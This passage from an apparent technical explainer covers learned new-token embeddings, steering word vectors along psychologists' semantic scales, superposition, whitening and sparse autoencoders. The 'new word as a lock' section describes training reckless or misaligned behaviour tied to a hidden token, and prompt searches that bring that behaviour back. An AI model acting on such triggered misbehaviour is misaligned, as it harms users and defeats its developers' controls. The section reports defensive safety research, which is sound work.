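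The three words did not keep separate meanings. The word for "short" produced likely answers 72% of the time, more often than the word for "likely" did (67%). The word for "likely" produced short answers 63% of the time. Many of the training examples asked for both qualities at once, so each word's vector probably picked up some of the other's meaning. The two words still differed, though, since a request for a numerical and likely answer produced a short one only 4% of the time.

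### Asking the model what its new word means

Because the new word fits into ordinary sentences, a researcher can ask the model to define it. Hewitt and colleagues call its definition a self-verbalization. After they trained a word on factually wrong responses, Gemma described such responses as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". None of the training examples described the responses in words.

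A model can produce a fluent definition that has nothing to do with its behaviour, so the team tested the definitions by putting them in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. They asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the replies into one instruction, and gave that to Gemma without the new word. On average, these instructions closed 83% of the gap.

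That figure may overstate how well Gemma can describe the word. Gemma's replies to the twelve questions contained the new word and could also show the trained behaviour, so Gemini could have inferred the behaviour from how they were written. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

Single-word synonyms come more directly from Gemma, and they did much worse. Some make sense to a person, such as "nonfunctional" for refusals, but others don't, such as "tiny", which closed 24% of the gap for wrong answers. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonym" for an odd word that still produces the behaviour.

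Many of the synonyms seem to describe the word the vector started from. For the frequent "like" vector, which started as a copy of "single", Gemma generated "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For the short text vector, which started from "accurate", it generated "exact", "precise" and "accurate". A trained vector can evidently control behaviour well even when the synonyms the model generates for it still reflect its starting word.

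In an informal experiment with the new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among its synonyms. The etymology was invented, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A tiramisu recipe shrank to three ingredients and the word "Repeat". The phrase also shortened the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never had the new token, from 37 sentences to 4.

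Nobody had trained "lack", and its vector had not changed, so the effect must already have been in Gemma. The new word only helped the researchers find it. Training changed only the new word's vector, but the word's meaning came from layers that also gave "lack" a meaning few English speakers would guess. An odd noun in that position is not enough to shorten answers, because asking for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences. A person might still read "a lack answer" as one with something missing, so the meaning may make some sense to people too. Google built both Gemma and Gemini, so the transfer to Gemini is less surprising than transfer to an unrelated model would be.

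### Selecting knowledge and storing it

If a new vector works by selecting something the layers already contain, it should do badly with a concept they lack. Sastre and Rosá (2026) tested this in *Concept Tokens* with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced a concept's name with a new token in texts about the concept, then trained the token's vector to help the model predict those texts. The training included no examples of the behaviour they wanted.

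One token was trained on Wikipedia's article on the Eiffel Tower. The model could then use it to answer questions about the tower's architect and location, write accurate summaries and draw analogies. Another token was trained on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, a fictional landmark in Montevideo. The model treated this token as a famous tower in Uruguay but regularly gave wrong names, dates and heights. In one test it wavered about whether the tower was in Montevideo or Buenos Aires.

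This was a qualitative test with ten prompts for each tower, but it suggests that a new vector can direct the layers to a general kind of thing more easily than it can supply new facts about it. The vector probably has enough capacity for such facts, since earlier studies, according to Sastre and Rosá, trained a single vector to make a frozen model reproduce a long passage word for word. A vector trained on many different passages at once seems to keep what they have in common and lose the details.

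Two further experiments tested whether a token trained on definitions could change the model's behaviour. In the first, the concept was hallucination, the invention of plausible but false answers. With no special instruction, the model answered 25.1% of 1,000 factual questions correctly, invented answers to 28.7%, and declined to answer the rest. Instructing it not to generate the new token's concept cut invented answers to 21.9% but also cut correct ones to 17.6%. Instructing it to generate the concept raised invented answers to 31.2%. The vector had captured the right concept, but the model apparently couldn't identify its false answers in advance. Using the ordinary word "hallucinations" in the instruction not to generate the concept had much the same effect, with 19.1% invented and 15.5% correct.

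In the second experiment, the new token worked better than the existing word "recasting", which refers to a teacher repeating a learner's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. When Sastre and Rosá told the model to use "recasting" on sentences with errors, it recast only 17% of them and explicitly corrected 78%. With the new token, it recast 62%. With all the definitions in the prompt, it recast 94%, but it also "corrected" 90% of sentences that had no errors, compared with 54% with the token. It asked the required follow-up question in only 63% of cases, compared with 98% with the token.

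### Longer words and new combinations

A new word can consist of several new tokens, each with its own vector. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, studied whether using more tokens helps. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to perform operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each, alone and in combination. Then they froze it and trained new words for two more operations. One shifts the digits to the right, so 472 becomes 247, and the other replaces odd digits with 0 and even ones with 1.

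They varied the length of each word from 1 to 200 tokens. With five or more tokens, the model was almost always right on the kinds of combination it had seen in training. On combinations with an operation left out of training, accuracy rose with length up to 20 tokens and then fell. Extra tokens apparently made it easier to fit the training combinations instead of learning the operation itself. LoRA had this problem to a greater degree, with nearly perfect accuracy on familiar combinations but the worst accuracy of the three methods on new ones.

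The two words also worked together in one prompt, although Berthon and colleagues had trained them separately. Separate units should combine this way, but both operations are close to ones the model already knew. For example, it had already learned to replace odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0, and the second new word only reverses this.

Existing words can select a procedure in a similar way. Berthon and colleagues gave several open models three examples of a logical operation on strings of 0s and 1s. Adding the name "XOR" to the examples improved accuracy more than adding a description of the operation. For the related but much rarer "XNOR", neither the name nor the description helped, presumably because the models had seen too little text about it.

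### Learning singular and plural from pictures

Grammar is a clearer test of how much the layers contribute. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) added two nouns, "wug" and "wugs", to frozen 2- and 4-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL, which accept images as well as text. Each noun was a single token, so the models couldn't use the "s" to tell that "wugs" was plural. One condition trained the nouns on pictures of one or several invented creatures, with captions such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs", whose other words didn't show number. The other used only sentences in which the verb or another word showed whether the noun was singular or plural. Each condition had only 30 examples.

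They then checked whether the models preferred "The tiny wug jumps" to "The tiny wug jump", and made the test harder by putting up to three other nouns between subject and verb. The models did better than chance in every case, though worse than with real nouns. This was true even for the words learned from pictures, which had never appeared with a verb that showed whether they were singular or plural.

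Training moved the vector for "wug" toward the singular and the vector for "wugs" toward the plural. To measure this, Studdiford and Misra averaged the vectors of 500 singular nouns and subtracted the average for their plurals, which gave a direction from plural to singular. In the smaller model, training on pictures moved "wug" 0.164 along this direction and "wugs" 0.118 the opposite way. Training on sentences moved them 0.088 and 0.051 in the same directions.

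Before adding the new words, the team had also identified the parts of the models' hidden states that control agreement between noun and verb. Intervening on those parts changed the verb after "wug" much as it did after a real noun. Thirty examples would not teach a model how agreement works, so that ability must have come from the frozen layers. Training only had to move the new vectors into a region that those layers already processed as singular or plural.

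### Reading a word without being able to write it

Keeping the new word out of the model's answers protects the guarantee, but we wouldn't normally say a person had learned a word if they could only obey it and never say it. Park and colleagues didn't block their new words from the output. When they asked the model to describe the word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes produced strings such as "Poornessily". They suspect these strings were attempts to write the new word, which had never appeared in a training response.

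A model can also learn to follow requests that use a new word without learning to recognise the concept in text. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested whether models could use a new word to identify text that showed its concept. Words trained only through "Give me a {new word} answer" failed in 11 of 12 trials on two small Qwen models. Africa and Holmes therefore added an output vector for the token and trained it with several kinds of question, such as asking the model to name the behaviour in a passage or to say which of two passages showed more of it.

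Trained vectors can also grow unusually long, which is a problem because the layers learned to process vectors within a certain range of lengths, and their response to a much longer one is hard to predict. Hewitt and colleagues added a penalty for any length above 1. With training on many sentence patterns, this raised the share of the gap closed by single words from 96% to 105%, but lowered it from 76% to 54% for two words together. It is unclear why. Africa and Holmes found that removing their own version of the penalty made little difference to recognition.

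### A new word as a lock

Africa and Holmes wanted a word that only a model's developer could use. They started from inoculation prompting, a method for fine-tuning on data that contains harmful examples. During training, each harmful example comes after an instruction that requests the bad behaviour. The model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction and shows it less when the instruction is absent. However, any user who types a similar instruction can bring the behaviour back.

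They replaced the instruction with a new token. First they trained the token's two vectors on a frozen model to stand for the bad behaviour, such as reckless advice about extreme sports. Next they froze those vectors and fine-tuned the model with LoRA, using the token alone as the instruction before each harmful example. Finally they deleted the vectors, so nothing a user types can produce the token.

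After ordinary inoculation on the sports data with some harmless examples mixed in, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed the old English instructions. After inoculation with the new token, it did so 0.1% of the time. The bad behaviour returned when Africa and Holmes restored the token's vector, so it was still in the model. The method failed for two other behaviours, harassment and agreeing with users' wrong answers. An automated search for effective prompts also brought back much of the reckless behaviour in Gemma-4-31B and some of it in OLMo-3.1-32B, but not in Qwen.

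The protection can hold even when the token's vector is close to that of a word a user could type. In OLMo, the trained vector stayed close to that of "thing", the word it had started from, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. Yet when Africa and Holmes typed "thing" into the fine-tuned model, its advice was less dangerous than the original model's. When they instead used an untrained token that was an exact copy of "thing", typing "thing" brought the behaviour back in Qwen and Gemma almost as strongly as the token itself.

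The difference showed up in the hidden states. Africa and Holmes recorded the middle-layer states produced by the new token and by about 1,040 typed prompts. They divided the distance from the token's state to the nearest typed state by the median distance between neighbouring typed states. A ratio well above that of most typed prompts means that typed text doesn't come near the token's state.

| | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
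|---|---|---|---|
| New token, before fine-tuning the layers | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| New token, after fine-tuning the layers | 7.9 | 2.7 | 22.4 |
| Value that 95% of typed prompts fall below | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Only Qwen's token was separate before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning more than doubled its value. In Gemma and OLMo, the separation appeared only after fine-tuning changed the layers. The protection therefore lay in the fine-tuned model's activations, not in the token's vector.

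The protection held in all three models, but their definitions of the sports word were again a poor guide to whether it had. When asked what the word meant, Qwen gave answers including "risky" and "careless", while Gemma offered "understand" and "lied", and OLMo offered "entity" and "object".

This use of a new word loses the guarantee that made the method attractive, because the fine-tuning changes how the model processes all text. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) had no such guarantee even before fine-tuning, because it trained all the weights of a 120-billion-weight model to teach it the meaning of a "quarantine" token. The training used about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that behave badly only when the token is present. After fine-tuning on risky advice under that token, the model gave such advice without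 the token in 21% of test answers, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better still, and prompts that merely resembled the ones from the fine-tuning brought back some of the bad behaviour.

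## Shifting a word along one dimension of meaning

A new token gets its whole meaning from training. A smaller change would keep "winter" as a season of snow and short days and alter only how strongly the model associates it with beauty. Psychologists have measured such properties of words since the 1950s, and their method makes it possible to test whether one of them can change alone in a model.

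In a method called the semantic differential, people rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft and hard or kind and cruel. Charles Osgood and his colleagues found that ratings on dozens of scales mostly reflect three underlying qualities: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later surveys found much the same three in many countries. The scales are therefore correlated in people, who tend to call soft things kind and strong things big. A model that learned its vocabulary from human writing may have picked up the same correlations.

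### Building a direction from antonyms

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for these ties in the input vectors of Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion weights. Their human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 Americans, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. They dropped 59 words that were not single tokens and 12 scales that were too similar to others, were too noisy or had too few antonyms, which left 301 words and 28 scales.

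To find the direction for a scale f, they took ten pairs of antonyms, such as good and bad or great and awful. They subtracted one input vector in each pair from the other, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged the ten results:

d_f = (1/10) Σ_j (a_j⁺ − a_j⁻) / |a_j⁺ − a_j⁻|

Here a_j⁺ and a_j⁻ are the vectors of the two words in pair j. Averaging matters because the two words in a single pair can differ in more than one way. "King" and "queen", for example, differ in gender but also name different playing cards. A word's position on the scale is the cosine similarity between its input vector and d_f.

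These positions correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. A correlation of 0.7 means the position accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, and 0.3 means it accounts for only 9%. So the directions partly match human judgments, though only weakly on some scales.

The directions also overlapped in a pattern that resembled the one in people's ratings. In the 12-billion-weight model, many pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. The more similar pairs tended to be scales on which people's ratings rose and fell together, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.76.

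Kozlowski and colleagues then used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of scales that account for the most variation. Three components accounted for 40 to 55% of the variance in the words' positions, compared with about 11% if the 28 scales had been unrelated. The first component was clearly evaluation in all three models. The second was closer to vividness than to potency, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other. The third was roughly activity.

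### Making "winter" more beautiful

A pattern in the input vectors might make no difference to what the model does. To find out, Kozlowski and colleagues changed the vectors. They took one word's row in the embedding matrix, w, and added the direction for one scale, at 0.35 of the length of w. Then they restored the original length:

w′ = |w| · (w + 0.35 |w| d) / |w + 0.35 |w| d|

where d is the direction scaled to length 1. Preliminary tests had suggested that a shift of this size left the word's basic meaning and the model's fluency intact.

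After the shift, they asked the model whether it associated the word more with, say, "kind" or "cruel", and began the answer so that the next token should be one of the two. They rescaled the probabilities of the two antonyms to sum to one, then averaged over the scale's ten antonym pairs and both orders of the options.

In their example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", and the model became more likely to call winter kind, although they had not shifted the word along the kind–cruel scale. Across all pairs of scales, this off-target effect grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the shifted direction and the measured one. In the 1-billion-weight model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. It was smaller in the two larger models, but the relationship was still clear. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights showed the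 same pattern somewhat more weakly.

### Why the effect follows the cosine

Suppose d and e are directions of length 1 for two scales. Adding s times d to a word's vector changes the word's position along e by

(s d) · e = s cos(d, e)

If the directions for "beautiful" and "kind" have a cosine of 0.3, shifting a word's vector of length 1 by 0.35 towards "beautiful" also moves it 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 towards "kind". Rescaling the vector to length 1 barely changes this. If the word started out perpendicular to both directions, the shifted vector has a length of √(1 + 0.35²), or about 1.06, so rescaling leaves it at 0.33 along "beautiful" and 0.099 along "kind", which is still a ratio of 0.3.

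Restoring the length also shrinks the word's position by about 6% on every scale perpendicular to the shift. A word that was very fast or very slow becomes slightly less so, even if speed has nothing to do with beauty.

This is only arithmetic on the vectors, and in principle it could have had no effect on the model's answers. The experiment shows that the answers still reflected the change after every layer had processed the vector.

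*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that two features can change independently only if the inner product of their directions is zero. That is right for a shift along a feature's own direction, but we can instead shift along d − 0.3e, which is d without its component along e. This shift is perpendicular to e and still points mostly towards "beautiful".

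| Shift (before restoring the length) | Change towards "beautiful" | Change towards "kind" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 × d | 0.350 | 0.105 |
| 0.35 × (d − 0.3e) | 0.319 | 0 |

The corrected shift loses 9% of its effect on beauty and no longer moves the word along the kindness scale. The same correction can work for all 27 other scales at once, because the vectors have far more dimensions than there are scales, but the shift then loses more of its effect on beauty. It is therefore geometrically possible to move a word along one scale without moving it along the others. However, the result may no longer be a change in beauty if the correction removed part of what "beautiful" means.

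### Two accounts of overlap

One reason directions overlap is that a network may store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks. When the features were rare enough, a network stored five of them in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their cosine is 0.31. If one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour gives 0.31 even when the neighbouring feature is absent. The network can remove this false signal by subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero. Errors then come mainly from inputs in which several features are present together, so the arrangement suits features that rarely occur.

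On the usual view of superposition, features overlap because the model packs more of them into its activations than there are dimensions. Which features interfere with each other is largely accidental, so the side effects of a shift should be small and hard to predict.

The overlap caused by packing in many features shrinks as models get wider. When a space of m dimensions holds many more than m well-spread vectors, their typical overlap is about 1/√m, according to Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They found roughly this trend among the output vectors of four families of open models. For 3,072 dimensions, 1/√m is 0.018, far below the overlaps of 0.1 to 0.3 between many of the scales. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that one layer can hold exponentially many features, relative to its number of neurons, in a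 form the next layer can easily read. A large model probably has room to keep kindness nearly perpendicular to beauty, so a lack of space alone doesn't explain why the two overlap.

The other account is that overlap reflects how meanings are related. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued in 1986 that networks generalise because their representations overlap, so what a network learns about one thing carries over to similar things. On this account, giving related properties perpendicular directions would discard useful information.

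Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed how a network can benefit from overlap. They listed which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of many Wikipedia passages, and trained a network to compress each list into a much shorter vector and then reconstruct it. "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passages, and the network gave them overlapping directions. When "December" was present, the overlap strengthened the reading for "Christmas", which was usually right. The twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" pointing towards the months they occur with. When a passage contained all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" cancelled out.

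Related words grouped strongly when the network had to compress the list into 200 numbers, and less strongly with 800. The grouping returned at 800 when training penalised large weights, as language model training often does. So the two accounts are partly compatible. Limited space or a penalty on large weights favours overlapping directions, and the statistics of the text determine which ones overlap.

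For the psychologists' scales, the evidence favours the second account. Accidental packing would not produce overlaps that correlate at 0.76 with a survey of Americans. But psychologists chose these scales to cover the main ways people judge things, so related meanings are likely among them. The result is weak evidence about whether an overlap between, for example, the directions for base64 text and rugby reflects related meanings or accidental packing.

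Words can also be associated in text without one implying the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites older word vectors, in which "programmer" − "man" + "woman" comes out close to "homemaker". That overlap comes from the text, but most people would still want an edit to avoid it. The study contrasts such cases with sentiment and toxicity, where some overlap may be inherent because toxic text is usually negative. The change in "winter" seems to lie in between. Finding winter more beautiful doesn't entail finding it kinder, but people make that kind of association too.

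### Whitening

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed a way to remove the overlap between concepts that can vary independently. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The choice between English and French and the choice between English and Russian are not separable, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

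Cosines between output vectors are hard to interpret. One could stretch or skew all the output vectors and change the last hidden states to compensate, which would alter the cosines but leave every probability the same. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the original arrangement. A cosine of 0.3 may therefore reflect the choice of coordinates as much as the relationship between the concepts.

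Park, Choe and Veitch looked for a ruler on which separable concepts are perpendicular. They assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the options but leaves a whole family of rulers, from which they took the simplest:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, a table of how much each entry varies across the vocabulary and how the entries vary together. Multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2), a step called whitening, and then taking the ordinary inner product gives the same answer. Whitening shrinks the directions along which the vocabulary varies a lot and stretches the others.

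Suppose the vectors have two entries that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 1. Whitening then halves the first entry. It turns the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6, into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

Park, Choe and Veitch estimated directions in Llama 2 7B for 27 concepts, including verb forms, capital letters, gender and pairs of languages. After whitening, most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, and most of the remaining overlaps made sense, such as those between different verb forms. They then added a gender shift, corrected with Σ⁻¹, to the model's last hidden state after "Long live the". As the shift grew, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. In the same kind of test, the shift raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king",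 so it changed gender but not capitalisation.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. It repeated a later analysis that uses the same whitening, with words for emotions in Gemma 2B. Words for joy clustered around zero on a sadness axis, where one would expect negative values. Invented categories of unrelated objects, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", came out just as perpendicular as real ones, as did categories built from untrained vectors. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever the model had learned. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but they have thousands, which is enough to produce a similar result.

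The objection also limits what we can conclude from the "queen" experiment. The change in the log-odds of "King" against "king" is exactly the strength of the shift times the whitened inner product between the gender direction and the difference between those two output vectors. If whitening makes that inner product close to zero, the odds can't move much. The experiment therefore confirms that the corrected shift works, but it isn't independent evidence that the model keeps gender and capitalisation separate. The corrected shift may still be enough for someone who only wants to change one property of the next word and leave another alone.

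When Kozlowski and colleagues applied whitening to their models, the average correlation between the words' positions and human ratings on the psychologists' scales fell by about 20%, for example from 0.5 to 0.4. They conclude that the overlap is part of the meaning rather than noise.

The comparison's design partly favours that conclusion. Ratings reflect associations, and people who like winter will probably rate it as both kinder and more beautiful, so removing what the scales share should make the positions agree less with such ratings. Park, Choe and Veitch were asking which properties can vary separately, whereas the survey measured which ones do vary together in people's judgements. Beauty and kindness can vary separately, since some things are beautiful and cruel. A corrected shift suits someone who wants "queen" in place of "king" with everything else the same. Someone who wants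 the model to treat winter as beautiful the way people do would lose some agreement with human ratings, although most of it survived whitening.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) combines the two views. It uses the same formula to compare concept directions across languages, and treats the overlap that remains after whitening as real association.

### Shifting the hidden state instead

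The experiment on "winter" could use only words that are single tokens. Kozlowski and Boutyline moved the test to hidden states, where most researchers try to steer models (*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, 2026). They used all 360 survey words and 32 scales in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B.

They built a vector for each word by running four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaging the hidden states over all the tokens in each prompt and then over the four prompts. The states came from layer 8 in the small model and layer 40 in the large one. They again found the direction for each scale by averaging the differences within ten pairs of antonyms, this time using vectors built with the same prompts.

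To steer a word, they added the direction, scaled to 0.33 of the hidden state's length, to the hidden state at both places where the word appeared in the question. They did not change the final position, where the model produces its answer, so any effect on the answer had to pass from the word to the end of the prompt through attention. It could not come from directly raising the probability of "soft" or "hard". In their example, steering "piano" towards "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to describe it as soft.

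The results matched those for the input vectors:

- The words' positions correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and a little over 0.8.
- Three components held more than 70% of the variance in those positions. Measured on the raw directions, which is a harder test, they held over 45% in the small model and over 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% if the 32 directions had been perpendicular.
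- The spillover from one scale to another was proportional to the cosine between their directions.

Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 32 billion weights, behaved similarly.

Spillover was much smaller in the 70-billion-weight model, but the effect on the intended scale was also about ten times weaker. Kozlowski and Boutyline think the large model is just harder to steer, which seems a better reading than that larger models keep properties further apart. A side effect is therefore reassuring only if it is small relative to the intended effect. Steering harder to get the same change in "beautiful" would probably increase the spillover too.

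Both studies measured the effects only with forced choices between two antonyms, so they don't show whether, for example, a more beautiful "winter" would also change how the model writes a story set in January.

### Whether smaller units would be separate

Perhaps these properties overlap because "beautiful" and "kind" are already mixtures, and the units underneath them are independent. The most common tool for finding such units is the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a hidden state x as a sum of learned directions d_i, each with its own strength f_i:

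x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

The vector b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises using many directions at once, so only a few strengths are above zero for any one token. Each direction is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

Some features resemble words or names, so they are candidates for separate units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether features are complete and indivisible. They compared autoencoders of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Some added features improved the approximation because they captured information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others duplicated what it already had, often in a more specific form.

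They then trained a second autoencoder to describe each of the 49,152 feature directions in a GPT-2 autoencoder as a combination of a few directions from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The feature for rugby included directions for sport, Ireland and words that start with R.

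These breakdowns accounted for only 55% of the variance in the features' directions. Still, when Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of the pieces and asked which of five features they came from, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The penalty on using many directions helps explain why an autoencoder learns such bundles. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, the autoencoder can describe a blue square with one. The penalty therefore favours the nine features, even though "blue square" combines two more basic concepts.

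An editor therefore faces the same difficulty at a smaller scale. Shifting along the "Einstein" feature changes several properties together, and changing the shared "scientist" piece instead would affect other scientists too. An editor could subtract the "scientist" piece from Einstein's direction alone, but as with removing kindness from beauty, what remains may no longer be the intended concept.

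Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic that basic units exist. They prove that if hidden states are sparse combinations of some set of basic features, and the combinations are varied enough, that set is essentially unique. Any smaller set that described the states exactly would need at least twice as many features for some inputs. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show such features exist, so they tested the theory's predictions on real models.

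One prediction is that a larger autoencoder should keep the common features of a smaller one. One study trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 features had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger one. Between 26% and 59% also matched across autoencoders trained on different collections of text.

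Peng and colleagues also found that some broad features, such as one for text starting with "a", disappeared as the autoencoder grew and came back when it grew further. The features no longer disappeared when smaller autoencoders were allowed to use more features at once, which suggests that splitting often results from too strict a limit on that number. Leask and colleagues also blame the pressure to use few features, but the two groups disagree about whether scaling up with a suitable limit would solve the problem. Leask and colleagues studied two small language models and no very large autoencoders, while Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, so neither result settles the question for the other's case.

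Basic features would not have to match words. One feature in an autoencoder with 4,096 features responded to "transform" in general. Peng and colleagues could describe it as a mixture of features from the largest autoencoder, including one for the Transformers film and toy franchise and one for electrical transformers. The largest autoencoder also had a chain of increasingly specific features, from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

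Even shifting a word along a basic feature would have side effects. The theory assumes more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, and a shift along one also moves the word along others. When one feature implies another, as jazz implies music, the data don't determine how much "music" a shift along "jazz" should contain. An autoencoder can subtract some of the "music" direction from the "jazz" direction, raise the strength of "music" to compensate, and describe every text equally well.

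The features closest to words respond to a single token and its variants. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that 91% of these features in GPT-2 Small were in the first layer. Whether a feature seemed necessary depended on the type of autoencoder used to find it. With one type, removing the feature could destroy the model's handling of the token, while with another, other features took over almost immediately.

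Steering with a clearly labeled feature can still have unexpected effects. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary with the prompt, sometimes go against the intended direction, and can't be reliably predicted from the texts in which a feature is active. Researchers have usually had to steer the model to find the side effects, so *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict from the autoencoder alone which features will affect others.

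## Raising the probability of one word

The shifts to "winter" changed how a model treats a word it reads, but OpenAI's trouble with goblins concerned a word its models wrote. Someone can make a model write "owl" more often by changing either the token's output vector or the hidden state that the model compares with all the output vectors. The two methods have very different side effects.

### Two places to push

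Adding a vector a to the output vector of "owl" changes that token's logit, u_t · h, by a · h and leaves every other logit alone. The ratio between any two other tokens' probabilities stays the same, as it did when a fourth token joined the earlier three-token example, because

p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j)

However, a · h varies from one position to the next. The edit raises the probability of "owl" wherever a · h is positive, which may include places where "hawk" was the right word, and lowers it wherever a · h is negative. Adding a constant to the logit would instead multiply the odds of "owl" by the same factor everywhere, even in unrelated text. So an edit on the output side can preserve the relative probabilities of the other tokens and still act in the wrong contexts. In a tied model, it also changes how the model processes "owl" as input.

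Adding a vector v to the hidden state moves every logit at once, each by u_t · v. Take a model with three tokens, two dimensions and a hidden state of zero, so that each token starts with a probability of 0.333. A push of 1 along the output vector of "owl" has these effects:

| Token | Output vector | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.534 |
| 087 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.358 |
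| Tuesday | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.108 |

Pushing toward "owl" also raises the probability of "087" at first. A small push makes a token more likely if the token's inner product with the push is above the average over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average starts at 0.333, below the 0.6 of "087", but it grows as "owl" becomes more likely. The probability of "087" therefore peaks at 0.363, when the push reaches about 0.69, and falls to 0.302 at a push of 2. Its odds against "Tuesday" keep growing, and by then they are 11 to 1.

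Moving the hidden state by 1 along (0, −1) instead raises the probability of "owl" almost as much and keeps the other two tokens equally likely. This direction is perpendicular to the output vector of "owl", so the logit of "owl" stays at 0, while the other two logits fall to −0.8. The probabilities become 0.527, 0.237 and 0.237. This works because the hidden state has two dimensions and there is only one ratio to preserve. A fourth token would add a second ratio, and in general no push in two dimensions would preserve both.

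### More tokens than dimensions

Real models have far more tokens than dimensions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,000, a push that raises only "owl" must have the same inner product with each of the other 99,999 output vectors. This gives 99,998 equations in 4,000 unknowns, and the only solution is a push of zero unless the output vectors have a very special arrangement.

The same limit applies to the whole list of scores. Put the output vectors into a table with 100,000 rows and 4,000 columns, and call the columns c_1 to c_4000. The list of logits is then

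z = h_1 c_1 + h_2 c_2 + … + h_4000 c_4000

The columns are the same for every text, and the layers control only the 4,000 multipliers, so the possible lists of logits span at most 4,000 of the 100,000 dimensions. If someone knows the logits of 4,000 tokens whose output vectors are linearly independent, they can solve for h and calculate the other 96,000. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) points out that when a company shows users its model's scores, 4,000 independent outputs are enough to express every other output as a combination of them.

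The limit rules out nearly all orderings of the vocabulary. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound on the number of orderings a model can produce. The bound grows like V^(2d) for V tokens and a width of d. For Olmo 3 8B, an open model with 100,352 tokens and a width of 4,096, it is roughly 10^41,000, out of about 10^458,000 conceivable orderings. Small weight changes can also alter which orderings are feasible. After a single training step on Pythia 70M, which changed no weight by more than 0.000122, none of the 100 full orderings previously recorded from the model was still feasible.

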